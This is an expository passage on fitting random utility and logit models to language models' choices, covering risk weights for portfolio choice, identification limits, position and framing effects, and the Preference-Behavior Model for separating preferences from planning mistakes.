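Suppose a model must choose between a safer portfolio, with a 6% return and a 20% standard deviation, and a riskier one, with 14% and 40%. R is 436 for the safer portfolio and 1,796 for the riskier one. The riskier portfolio adds 8 points of return and 1,360 units of R, so a model with a risk weight of b = 8/1,360, or about 0.0059, is indifferent. GPT-4o's estimated risk weight of 0.007 gives the safer portfolio a utility of 2.9 and the riskier one a utility of 1.4. With its estimated precision of 0.381, it chooses the safer one about 64% of the time. Qwen 3 14B, with a risk weight of 0.003 and a precision of 0.632, chooses the safer one about 8%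 of the time, or 10% with the less rounded weight of 0.0033.

### From softmax to an estimate

The derivation of the binary logit extends to a language model's whole vocabulary. Each token i now has the total uᵢ + τeᵢ, its logit plus a Gumbel shock scaled by the temperature. If token i's shock is x, a rival token j falls short with probability exp(−e^(−x)·e^((uⱼ−uᵢ)/τ)). Multiplying these probabilities over all rivals and averaging over x, again with t = e^(−x), gives

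P(i) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−Kt) dt = 1/K, with K = Σⱼ exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ)

and 1/K is the softmax probability of token i. McFadden's formula for choices among many options is the same, with utilities in place of logits.

Buchanan and Foster assume that the labels' logits follow λV. Under this assumption, the log odds of A against B at a temperature of 1 are λΔμ − λbΔR + π, where π is the position premium.

If this formula held exactly, two pairs of portfolios would be enough to find λ and b. Suppose that, after the swap correction removes π, the log odds of choosing the safer portfolio in the example are 0.58, and that they fall to −2.02 when the riskier portfolio's standard deviation falls from 40% to 25%. The difference in return is the same in both pairs, but the difference in R falls from 1,360 to 385. This drop of 975 lowers the log odds by 2.60, so λb is about 0.00267. Substituting this value into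 the formula for the first pair gives λ = 0.381 and b = 0.007, the estimates for GPT-4o.

Real logits do not fit the formula exactly, so for open-weight models Buchanan and Foster regress the corrected logit gap on Δμ and ΔR across hundreds of pairs. The coefficient on Δμ estimates λ. To get b, they divide the coefficient on ΔR by this estimate and reverse the sign.

For closed models, they asked each question 20 times and used maximum likelihood, which finds the parameters that make the observed answers most probable. If Yⱼ of the nⱼ valid answers to question j are A, and the formula predicts A with probability pⱼ, the method maximizes

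Σⱼ [Yⱼ log pⱼ + (nⱼ − Yⱼ) log(1 − pⱼ)]

The information in an answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model picks a given option. This is 0.25 for an even choice and about 0.01 when the model picks one option 99% of the time. A researcher who can only count answers therefore learns almost nothing from a question with an obvious answer, but one who can read the logits can still use it.

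The choice of pairs also matters, because no regression could separate the effects of return and risk if higher returns always came with proportionally higher risk. Buchanan and Foster built 170 portfolios, with returns from 2 to 18% and standard deviations from 10 to 55%. An algorithm picked pairs in which the differences in return and in R were large and as unrelated as possible. It chose 680 pairs for the open-weight models and 400 for the closed ones, leaving out pairs in which one portfolio was clearly better.

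### Results for twelve models

Before estimating utilities, Buchanan and Foster ran six checks, each scored from 0 to 1:

- Completeness is the share of probability that falls on the listed labels.
- Reflexivity is 1 if the model splits evenly between two identical portfolios.
- Monotonicity is the share of pairs in which the model favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk.
- Transitivity is the share of three-portfolio chains that do not form a cycle.
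- Continuity tests whether the model passes through indifference as a portfolio gradually improves from worse than a reference portfolio to better than it.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is 1 if adding a clearly inferior third portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged.

Every model scored 1 on monotonicity and continuity, but both tests are easy to pass. A model that ignored risk would also satisfy monotonicity, and the continuity test starts from endpoints that the model ranks on opposite sides of the reference portfolio, so its log odds have to cross zero somewhere between them. The table gives the other scores and the estimates. Fit is R² for the seven open-weight models at the top and a pseudo-R² for the closed models below them, so fit can't be compared between the two groups.

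| Model | λ | b | Fit | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.632 | 0.003 | 0.936 | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.311 | 0.003 | 0.889 | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.482 | 0.004 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.098 | 0.011 | 0.897 | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
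| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.249 | 0.008 | 0.911 | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.039 | 0.009 | 0.886 | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.162 | 0.005 | 0.939 | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.004 | 0.634 | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.284 | 0.005 | 0.425 | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.381 | 0.007 | 0.822 | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
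| GPT-4o mini | 0.488 | 0.004 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.044 | 0.004 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

All twelve models are risk averse, and their risk weights differ by a factor of nearly four. In the example above, Ministral 3, Gemma 2, the smaller Llama and GPT-4o would usually take the safer portfolio, and the other eight would usually take the riskier one.

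### Do observed logits identify a preference?

In their conference slides *Do LLMs Have a Utility Function?*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) call the match between token sampling and McFadden's model "a formal equivalence, not a metaphor". They argue that, because they observe the logits, "the identification of preferences is not based on the shock distribution", which economists normally have to assume. Reading the logits does remove the need to assume anything about decoding noise. But the equivalence describes only how a token is drawn, so it also holds for factual answers. If a model completes "The capital of France is" with a logit for "Paris" 9 higher than for "Lyon", nobody would conclude that the model prefers Paris.

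The evidence for a preference is that return and risk explain 89 to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' corrected logit gaps between portfolios. But a model that predicted what a typical investor would choose could produce the same pattern.

The logit also includes systematic errors. If a model treats every standard deviation as 20% larger than the prompt states, its variances are 44% too large. Because variance makes up most of R, the estimated risk weight will be roughly 1.4 times the true one, even though the regression could fit almost perfectly.

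The estimates also require λ to be the same for every pair, but Buchanan and Foster's robustness checks cast doubt on this. When they replaced the selected pairs with randomly drawn ones, Gemma 4's λ rose from 1.48 to 2.03 and Qwen 3 14B's from 0.63 to 0.87, while the models' risk weights barely changed. Random pairs tend to have smaller differences in utility, so the log odds probably grow less than proportionally with the difference. A λ fitted to widely spaced portfolios would then understate how strongly these models respond to small differences. R² also fell, from 0.94 to 0.63 for Qwen 3 14B. Some of that drop is expected with smaller differences, but the unexplained part is variation that the utility function misses rather than sampling noise, because an open-weight model gives the same logits each time it reads the same prompt.

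The position premium also varies with the portfolios being compared. Qwen 3 14B's reflexivity score implies a premium of nearly 8 in log odds when the portfolios are identical, but its premium averaged 1.4 in the estimation pairs. Across the seven open-weight models, position decided none of the choices in which one portfolio was clearly better, 14% of those that traded return against risk, and 42% of those between portfolios with equal estimated utility.

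Within a single prompt, softmax satisfies IIA automatically, because the odds of A against B depend only on their two logits. But adding option C changes the prompt, so the model computes new logits for A and B. The IIA results show that the gap between these logits often changes, which would not happen if they reflected only the value of each portfolio. A utility function estimated from pairs may therefore predict choices from longer lists badly.

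Buchanan and Foster's index makes this failure hard to compare across models, because it measures the shift in log odds, which grows with λ. Gemma 4 has the lowest and therefore worst score, 0.122, which corresponds to a shift of about 2.7. Dividing that shift by the model's λ of 1.482 gives 1.8 percentage points of return. The smaller Llama has the highest score, 0.920, which corresponds to a shift of only 0.16, but dividing by its λ of 0.039 gives about 4 points. By this rough conversion, Gemma 4 is the least affected of the seven open-weight models, despite its score.

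The wording of the question changes the risk weights by far more than their standard errors. Buchanan and Foster repeated the task, presenting the same numbers in a compact table and in a more neutral sentence.

| Model | b, original wording | b, compact table | b, neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
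| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |

Each wording makes a different model the most cautious. In the example pair, where the threshold is 0.0059, three of these models favour the safer portfolio with the original wording, one does with the compact table, and none do with the neutral sentence. The smaller Llama's risk weight drops almost to zero with the compact table, but its λ is so low that its rate of choosing the safer portfolio falls only from 54% to 46%. Its choices provide little evidence about its attitude to risk under either wording. Gemma 4's estimates hardly change, so they are better evidence of a stable attitude to risk, at least for questions of this kind.

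### When more risk aversion looks like indifference

The form of the utility function can also prevent identification. Buchanan and Foster cite a 2018 warning by Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester about adding random shocks to the expected utilities that economists commonly use for risky choices. As risk aversion grows, the difference in utility between two gambles can shrink towards zero, so an extremely cautious chooser looks indifferent.

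A chooser might have a choice between $200 for certain and an even chance of $100 or $400. In this example, the utility of x hundred dollars is −e^(−rx), where a higher r means more risk aversion, and λ is 20.

| Risk aversion r | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of taking the certain $200 | 52% | 76% | 78% | 73% | 61% | 52% |

The chooser with r = 0.5 values the gamble at about $198, and the one with r = 5 values it at $114. Yet both take the certain $200 52% of the time, so repeating this question any number of times would not distinguish them. When r is large, e^(−rx) is close to zero for every payoff, so the difference in utility between the options is small compared with the shocks.

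Buchanan and Foster avoid this by making V linear in b. In their portfolio example, the log odds of the safer choice are λ(1,360b − 8), which rise steadily with b. The drawback is that a higher return lowers V beyond some point. For Ministral 3, that point is a return of about 44%, well above the experiment's maximum of 18%.

Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, accept the criticism but think it "may have gone too far". They show that it doesn't apply to some models already in use, including one that adds the shocks to each gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount the chooser values as much as the gamble. In the example, the certain $200 exceeds the gamble's certainty equivalent by $2 at r = 0.5 and by $86 at r = 5. If λ is 2 per hundred dollars, the chance of taking the $200 rises from 51% to 85%. A study of a language model's risk aversion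 should therefore report both the utility function and where the noise enters.

### Reasoning before the answer

When a model reasons before it answers, its choice rate is an average over the chains of thought it might write. If g_c is the log odds of A after chain c, then

P(A) = Σ_c P(c) / (1 + exp(−g_c))

This is a mixture of logits, one for each chain. Suppose 70% of chains end with log odds of 5 in favour of A and 30% with log odds of 5 in favour of B. The model answers A 70% of the time, but averaging the final log odds over many runs gives 2, which implies a rate of 88%, so the researcher has to average the probabilities instead.

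A mixture generally violates IIA even if each chain follows a logit. Suppose half of a model's chains focus on safety and always recommend the safe portfolio, while the other half focus on return and always recommend the risky one. If the researcher adds a second, equally good risky portfolio, the return-focused chains will split evenly between the two risky portfolios. The odds of the safe portfolio against the original risky one go from 1:1 to 2:1. A single logit that began at 1:1 would keep those odds and give each of the three portfolios a third of the choices.

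Temperature no longer acts as a simple scale either. Halving it when the model picks its final token moves the 70% rate in the first example by less than half a percentage point. Halving it during the reasoning changes which chains the model writes, and the effects depend on the question.

Buchanan and Foster gave four open-weight models a version of the task that asked for reasoning before the choice.

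| Model | λ, direct | λ, reasoning | b, direct | b, reasoning | π, direct | π, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.039 | 0.182 | 0.0091 | 0.0050 | 0.17 | 2.63 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.098 | 0.237 | 0.0114 | 0.0065 | 0.38 | 1.52 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.249 | 0.260 | 0.0079 | 0.0097 | 0.72 | 2.13 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.311 | 0.608 | 0.0031 | 0.0039 | 0.30 | −1.14 |

Reasoning made all four models more responsive to utility, but their position premiums grew even faster. For the small Llama, coming first was worth 4 to 5 percentage points of return without reasoning and about 14 with it. On exam questions, though, reasoning usually weakens position effects. These four models are small and fairly old, so the result may not hold for current reasoning models, but it means researchers cannot assume that reasoning will remove position bias from preference questions.

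### Three other applications

Three other studies fit random utility models to different kinds of choices. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, had models divide money with another player. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* had models book hotel rooms for a user. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had them shop on a simulated website.

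| Study | Choice | Data | Unit of the results | Assumption that carries most weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and Foster | One of two portfolios | 680 or 400 pairs, in both orders | Percentage points of return | λ is the same for every pair |
| Cook and colleagues | Share of a pot to give away | 120 offers per model in the basic game | Share of the pot | The model understands the rules of the game |
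| *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* | One of two hotel rooms | 240 pairs, one answer to each | Hong Kong dollars | Errors are independent across pairs |
| Allouah and colleagues | One of eight products | About 3,900 pages per model | Percentage of the price | The weights are the same for every kind of product |

#### Dislike of unequal shares

Cook and colleagues used a version of the dictator game in which the model offers the other player a share p of a pot. If the other player refuses, the model keeps everything. They estimated a utility function from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

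V(p) = (1 − p) − a·max(1 − 2p, 0) − d·max(2p − 1, 0)

The weight *a* measures dislike of being ahead of the other player, and *d* measures dislike of being behind. A chooser whose *a* is above 0.5 prefers an even split to keeping the whole pot. After conversion from logarithms, the estimates of *a* are between 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the nine models with results and 0.17 for the ninth, Llama 4 Maverick. An earlier meta-analysis found 0.42 for people. A tenth model, Gemma 3, always offered nothing, so Cook and colleagues had no variation in its offers from which to estimate its weights.

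However, offers in this game cannot determine the size of these weights. The log odds of offering p rather than half are −λ(2a − 1)(½ − p) for smaller offers and −λ(1 + 2d)(p − ½) for larger ones. The data therefore identify only two numbers, λ(2a − 1) and λ(1 + 2d), which depend on three unknowns. For Mistral Small 3.2, the published estimates correspond to a = 2.32, d = 1.75 and λ = 3.39, but a = 1.12, d = 0.26 and λ = 10 give almost exactly the same probability for every offer. If we rule out negative values of d, a must be at least 0.90. So the finding that this model dislikes being ahead more than people do still holds, but the size of the difference is unknown.

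Some generous offers may also reflect a misunderstanding of the game. Phi 4 explained an offer of 40% partly by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50%. Acceptance matters in the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but in this game a refusal would have given Phi 4 the whole pot. The estimator still treats the offer as evidence of a preference for equality.

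The offers also changed easily with the prompt. Llama 4 Scout offered about 1% when it advised the dictator and about 45% when it played the dictator itself. When Cook and colleagues described the same payoffs as a currency trade, it offered nothing. This drop is not necessarily an error, because a model may reasonably care about a person and not about an institutional buyer. Assigned personas explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% for the other models tested.

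Cook and colleagues acknowledge that the Fehr–Schmidt function can rationalize almost any behaviour in this game. Their second task, a job search, was a stricter test. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted a permanent wage below their unemployment benefit, which no degree of patience can justify.

#### The price of a harbour view

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, each hotel room had a price and six other features. A model's willingness to pay for a feature is the feature's weight divided by the weight on price, so λ cancels, as it does from the risk weight. The table shows estimates in Hong Kong dollars per night, first with the rooms in their original order and then swapped.

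| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511, 193 | 116, 365 | 264, 241 | 771 |
| Club access | 1,874, 1,529 | 1,349, 1,473 | 849, 725 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616, 1,234 | 712, 747 | 439, 403 | 122 |

All three models valued club access and cancellation more than people did, and the view less, whichever order the rooms were in, so these comparisons are fairly reliable. But swapping the rooms tripled the value of a view for GPT-4o and cut it by more than half for Llama, so the exact value is unreliable.

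Longer descriptions also went with higher values. Removing the mention of breakfast and evening cocktails roughly halved the value of club access. Adding a passage about beautiful boats and sunsets almost doubled the value of the view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two models. The study treats this as sensitivity to framing, but the extra words also describe a better view and a club that offers more. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to add words that carry no information about quality.

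The method failed in three ways. Llama 3.2 3B always took the first room, so its choices contained no information about how it valued the features. When the prompt described the user as a student travelling cheaply, Gemini always took the cheaper room. Maximum likelihood then has no finite solution, because a more negative weight on price always improves the fit. When the prompt combined a business traveller with examples of expensive choices, Gemini's estimated weight on price became positive, which made its estimated willingness to pay for every feature negative. Gemini may have treated a high price as a sign of comfort, in which case its willingness to pay can't be estimated from these choices.

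#### Eight products on a page

Allouah and colleagues asked three models to pick one of eight products on a page for a typical shopper. They randomized each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and badges. A separate constant for each product captured the effect of its brand and description. Because badges were assigned at random, a badge's coefficient cannot reflect the quality of the products that carry it. The next table converts the coefficients into the price increase that would cancel each advantage.

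| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

Random assignment identifies how each feature affects the choice, but not whether the effect reflects a preference. The effect of the top row is almost certainly an error, and telling the models to ignore position did not remove it. The badge's effect is harder to classify, because a model that took the badge as evidence of quality would be acting on a belief about the product, and a shopper might want it to do so. These effects can also change between versions of a model. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row in its preview and the top row in its official release.

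The same study provides a test of whether λ is constant. Allouah and colleagues also showed models eight listings that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. GPT-4.1's coefficient on ratings is 8.3, so the higher rating should raise the better listing's log odds against each rival by 0.83, and the model should pick it about 25% of the time. GPT-4.1 actually picked it about 85% of the time. When only one feature differs, the model picks the better listing far more reliably than its choices on ordinary pages would suggest. Listings on those pages differ in many ways, and the model is prompted to reason about them before choosing, so the fitted logit averages over chains of reasoning that weigh the features differently. Its coefficients describe choices on such pages and cannot safely be used to predict simpler comparisons.

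## Estimating preferences and mistakes together

The logit has a single parameter for noise, the precision λ. Lowering λ moves every choice rate towards an even split. But poor planning causes mistakes that all go in one direction, and a researcher who allows only for noise may interpret them as a preference.

In an example two-round game, a language model and a scripted partner each receive 10 tokens per round and decide how many to contribute to a shared project. Each contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to the player who gave it and 0.9 to the other player, so a player who contributes 10 tokens ends up with 4 fewer and the other player gets 9 more. According to the prompt, the partner will contribute in round 2 whatever the model contributed in round 1.

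| Chooser | Gives in round 1 | Gives in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, plans ahead | 10 | 0 |
| Selfish, considers only the current round | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish, gives the next round less than 4/9 of the weight of this one | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish, plans ahead, doesn't believe the partner will copy | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish, plans ahead, strongly tends to repeat itself | 10 | 10 |
| Cares equally about both players | 10 | 10 |

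A researcher who assumed perfect planning and no habits would mistake a selfish model's zero in round 1 for noise and a habitual 10 in round 2 for generosity.

### Lapses and low precision

Plain noise can come from low precision or from lapses, in which the chooser ignores the options' values. The table compares a chooser with low precision to one who lapses. The percentages show how often each chooser takes the better option, and ΔV is that option's advantage in value.

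| ΔV | λ = 1, no lapses | λ = 2, lapse rate of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 64% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 4 | 98% | 80% |
| 8 | almost 100% | 80% |

Lapses cap the rate of choosing the better option at 1 − ε/2, here 80%, however much better it is. On close choices, the two choosers take the better option 62% and 64% of the time, and it would take thousands of answers to tell these rates apart. About 20 answers are usually enough when the difference between the options is 4. The chooser with low precision then has a 70% probability of taking the better option all 20 times, compared with about 1% for the chooser who lapses.

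With more than two options, lapses and low precision also produce different kinds of mistakes. If there are eleven options and a lapse rate of 11%, even the worst option gets 1% of the choices. Low precision concentrates the mistakes on options that are nearly as good as the best one. This comparison assumes that a lapse is equally likely to produce any answer. A language model that defaults to one number, such as 5, would fit neither pattern.

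### The Preference-Behavior Model

Abels and colleagues combined several kinds of mistake in one statistical model, the Preference-Behavior Model (PBM), and fitted it to language models' choices in games like the one above. Its utility function is

U = (1/10) × {w_m[(1 − s)X + sY] − w_q|X − Y| + w_eE}

X is the language model's total earnings, Y the partner's, and E an environmental outcome that the prompt lists separately from the money. The weights w_m and w_e measure concern for money and for the environment, and s is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner's earnings. A positive w_q means the chooser dislikes inequality, and a negative w_q means the chooser likes it.

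The choices can identify only s and the exchange rates w_q/w_m and w_e/w_m. The sizes of w_m, w_q and w_e add up to one, which fixes the scale of utility. Because of this convention, a model with a higher precision λ does not necessarily make less noisy choices between amounts of money. One extra token for the chooser itself adds w_m(1 − s)/10 to utility if inequality does not matter, so a selfish model with w_m = 0.5 and λ = 40 responds to money exactly as one with w_m = 1 and λ = 20 does.

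The PBM has five behavioural parameters. Besides the precision λ and the lapse rate ε, these are:

- **Discount factor (γ):** the weight on the next round relative to the current one.
- **One-step planning (ω):** the probability that the chooser considers only the current round.
- **Repetition bias (ρ):** the log odds that an action gains because the chooser took it last time. A negative value favours switching.

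A chooser who plans ahead gives each action the value Q_full, which is the average immediate change in utility plus γ times the value of playing optimally afterwards. A chooser who considers only the current round uses Q_one, the average immediate change alone. For each way of planning r, the logit gives

P_r(a) = exp(λQ_r(a) + ρR_a) / Σ_b exp(λQ_r(b) + ρR_b)

where R_a is 1 if action a repeats the previous action and 0 otherwise. With eleven actions, the combined rule is

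P(a) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)P_full(a) + ωP_one(a)] + ε/11

Discounting and one-step planning both make a chooser neglect the future, but they produce different patterns of contributions. In the two-round game, a selfish chooser loses 0.4 now and gains 0.9γ later for each token it gives in round 1. A chooser with γ just above 4/9 is nearly indifferent, so its contributions spread over the whole range. A precise chooser with γ = 1 and ω = 0.5 gives 10 about half the time and 0 the other half.

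### What the priors assume

Abels and colleagues estimated all the parameters together by Bayesian inference. This method starts from a prior, a distribution of how plausible each value is before seeing the data, and updates it according to how well each combination of values predicts the observed choices. The updated distribution, called the posterior, also shows which explanations the data cannot separate. If low contributions could come from either selfishness or short-sightedness, both explanations remain plausible in the posterior, and the interval for s is wider than if the researcher had assumed perfect planning.

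The priors give equal weight to all combinations of preference weights but favour competent behaviour. The prior means are 0.8 for γ and 0.2 for both ω and ε. The prior median of λ is about 30, at which a selfish chooser takes an option worth one extra token 95% of the time. When the data are ambiguous, these priors make the estimates more likely to attribute a choice to the language model's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that some assumption of this kind about rationality is necessary, and stating it as a prior lets other researchers change it.

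### Which choices inform which parameter

The data come from Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B playing three games of one to five rounds. The public goods game is the shared project described above. In the collective-risk dilemma, two players who together contribute less than a threshold may lose between a quarter and all of the tokens they kept that round. In the common-pool resource dilemma, players put effort into drawing on a shared stock that can collapse if they draw too much.

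Abels and colleagues varied the scenarios so that different preferences would lead to different actions. For example, a contribution in the public goods game sometimes helps the environment and sometimes harms it. When it harms the environment, concern for the partner is a reason to contribute, but concern for the environment is a reason not to.

| Variation | What it mainly informs |
|---|---|
| One-round games, where planning and repetition play no part | Preference weights, λ and ε |
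| Unequal starting money and unequal returns | s and w_q |
| Size and direction of the environmental effect | w_e |
| Number of rounds, and partners who do or don't react | γ and ω |
| Different previous actions in otherwise identical situations | ρ |
| Scenarios in which one action is far better | ε |
| Ten repetitions of the same scenario | λ and ε |

Some parameters have no effect when others are zero. If γ is zero, a chooser who plans ahead behaves like one who doesn't, so any value of ω fits the choices equally well. Likewise, any value of s fits equally well if w_m is zero.

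The repetitions help because a stable preference cannot explain different answers to the same scenario. But the PBM's likelihood treats each answer as independent evidence, so if a language model misreads one scenario in the same way all ten times, the estimates can look more certain than they are.

### Comparisons with restricted versions

To test the PBM, Abels and colleagues fitted it to three quarters of the scenarios and predicted choices in the rest. They used 23 personas, which were instructions to the language model about what to value. Each persona began as a set of numerical weights, which the researchers then put into words. They compared the full PBM with four restricted versions.

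| Preferences | Planning and errors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As instructed | Perfect planning, almost no noise | The full PBM generally predicts better |
| As instructed | All five parameters fitted | The full PBM predicts better on every measure in every game |
| As instructed | Perfect planning, λ fitted | The full PBM predicts better on every measure in every game |
| Fitted | Perfect planning, almost no noise | The full PBM predicts better on most measures |

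In the first three rows, fitting the preferences improves prediction even when the restricted version allows for all five kinds of mistake. The language models may therefore have followed the instructions imperfectly, or the wording may have conveyed the intended weights imprecisely.

The last row is weaker evidence about planning. "Almost no noise" means a λ of 10,000. At that value, one token of a selfish chooser's own money can change the log odds by 1,000, so even one unexpected answer is almost impossible under the restricted version. Nearly any allowance for noise would therefore improve its likelihood.

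Abels and colleagues don't compare their model with an ordinary logit for these games, which would fit preferences and λ but assume perfect planning. They also don't remove one kind of mistake at a time. Their results show that allowing for error helps, but not whether discounting, one-step planning, repetition and lapses each improve on a single noise term.

Better predictions also would not prove that the PBM had correctly separated preferences from mistakes. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that "joint estimation does not establish a unique separation between preferences and decision-making".

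### When beliefs are unknown as well

In these games the prompt states the rules and the risks. Many decisions instead depend on the chooser's beliefs about uncertain outcomes, which are another unknown. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) studies a chooser who has a probability and a utility for each possible consequence and values an option by its expected utility, the average utility weighted by those probabilities. Utilities range from 0 for the worst consequence to 1 for the best. Choices follow a logit whose precision Helzner calls sensitivity, because it measures how closely choices track expected utility.

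If the expected utilities are known and not all equal, the choice probabilities identify λ. But beliefs and utilities affect choices only through their product. If an option has a 50% chance of leading to a middling consequence with a utility of 0.6, and otherwise leads to the worst one, with a utility of 0, its expected utility is 0.3. It is also 0.3 if the probability is 60% and the middling consequence's utility is 0.5. We cannot tell from choices involving this option which pair of numbers is right. Other options add information, but in Helzner's simulations, beliefs and utilities were still poorly separated with realistic amounts of data.

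Choices between lotteries with stated probabilities can solve this problem. Suppose a chooser is indifferent between a 50% chance of the middle consequence and a 30% chance of the best one, where both lotteries otherwise give the worst consequence. Then the middle consequence has a utility of 0.6. Helzner proves that a sufficiently varied set of such lotteries identifies the utilities and λ together.

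In simulations, however, including choices with known probabilities hardly helped. Helzner compared 50 choices with unknown probabilities to a mix of 25 such choices and 25 with known probabilities. The mix narrowed the intervals for the utilities by a median of only 0.8% and did not measurably reduce the errors in the estimates. It did not detectably improve the estimate of λ either, whereas doubling the number of choices with unknown probabilities from 25 to 50 cut the error in λ by 27%.

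The gain is so small because choices are very noisy at the λ values used in these simulations, whose median was 1. If the middling consequence has a utility of 0.4 instead of 0.6, the chance of taking the first lottery in the example falls only from 50% to 47.5%. Distinguishing these two chances takes about 1,500 answers. With a λ of 20, the chance would fall to 12%, and about a dozen answers would often be enough. Known-probability questions could therefore be more useful for a chooser with a high λ, provided the lotteries are close enough in value for its choices to vary.

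### An application to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Helzner applied the method to two language models from 2024. Each model wrote an assessment of 30 insurance claims and then repeatedly chose which of two to four claims most deserved investigation. It did the same with 30 gambles on urns, some with partly unknown contents. There were 300 choices at each of five temperatures. The table shows how much λ changed per unit of temperature, with 90% intervals.

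| Language model | Insurance claims | Urn gambles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −24.6 (−52.4 to −6.7) | −38.4 (−72.1 to −10.0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.9 (−42.9 to 30.8) | −15.0 (−52.2 to 19.6) |

GPT-4o's choices tracked expected utility less closely at higher temperatures in both tasks. Claude's results are inconclusive. Helzner calculated that the insurance data could reliably detect only a slope steeper than about −36 and would probably have missed a decline as large as GPT-4o's. The probability that GPT-4o's insurance slope is more negative than Claude's is 82%, which is too low to establish a difference between the models.

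Sampling noise alone cannot explain the size of these λs. If it were the only source of error in a single-token choice, λ would be inversely proportional to temperature, so it would fall by a factor of five between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.5 and be infinite at zero. GPT-4o's λ for the gambles fell only from 107 to 52 over that range, and it was 110 at zero. Most of the estimated noise at low temperatures is therefore probably variation in choices that the fitted utilities and beliefs don't explain. Temperature also changed the written assessments, so even the decline in λ may not come from sampling the final choice.

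The beliefs remain unidentified in this application. Helzner described each item by 32 numbers taken from the written assessment, which leaves 64 free parameters for beliefs about the claims. With 30 claims, the choices can determine at most 29 independent differences in expected utility, no matter how many times the same questions are answered.

If a language model avoids urns with unknown contents only because the odds are unknown, the method can still attribute the choice to a belief that those urns will give bad draws. λ would then stay high. Helzner therefore uses λ only to compare conditions within the same design, not as a general score for rationality.

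### Testing the method on simulated choosers

Before applying such a method to a language model, researchers can check whether it works on simulated choosers with known preferences. In a parameter recovery test, they pick parameter values, simulate choices using those values, fit the statistical model to the choices and compare the estimates with the true values.

Helzner ran this test with 50 simulated choosers. The 90% intervals for λ contained the true value for 45 of them, as expected, though the method underestimated the largest values. The intervals for beliefs and utilities were wide, and errors in one were correlated with errors in the other. Recovery tests can reveal this kind of trade-off, which may not be obvious from the equations.

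Simulation-based calibration checks whether the stated uncertainty is right. The researcher repeatedly draws true parameters from the prior, simulates choices, fits the model and records where each true value ranks among the posterior draws. If the calculation is correct, every rank is equally likely. Too many extreme ranks mean the posteriors are too narrow. In Helzner's 999 simulations, the estimates of λ, beliefs and utilities passed this test.

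A method can pass simulation-based calibration even if the data were uninformative. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is well calibrated where it rains on 30% of days, but the forecast never helps anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Similarly, a method that returned the prior regardless of the choices would pass. The test also examined one parameter at a time, so it could not show that beliefs and utilities trade off against each other.

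Abels and colleagues report neither test for the PBM. A recovery test could simulate selfish choosers with different planning habits in the same 500 scenarios and measure how often the PBM's estimates wrongly attribute short-sighted choices to a preference. But both tests use simulated choosers who follow the assumed model, so the estimates could still be misleading for a language model that makes some other kind of mistake.

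### Identifying how much the future counts

Economists face the same problem when they study decisions with later consequences, such as whether to apply for welfare benefits. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) shows that any discount factor can fit the choices without further restrictions on the utilities.

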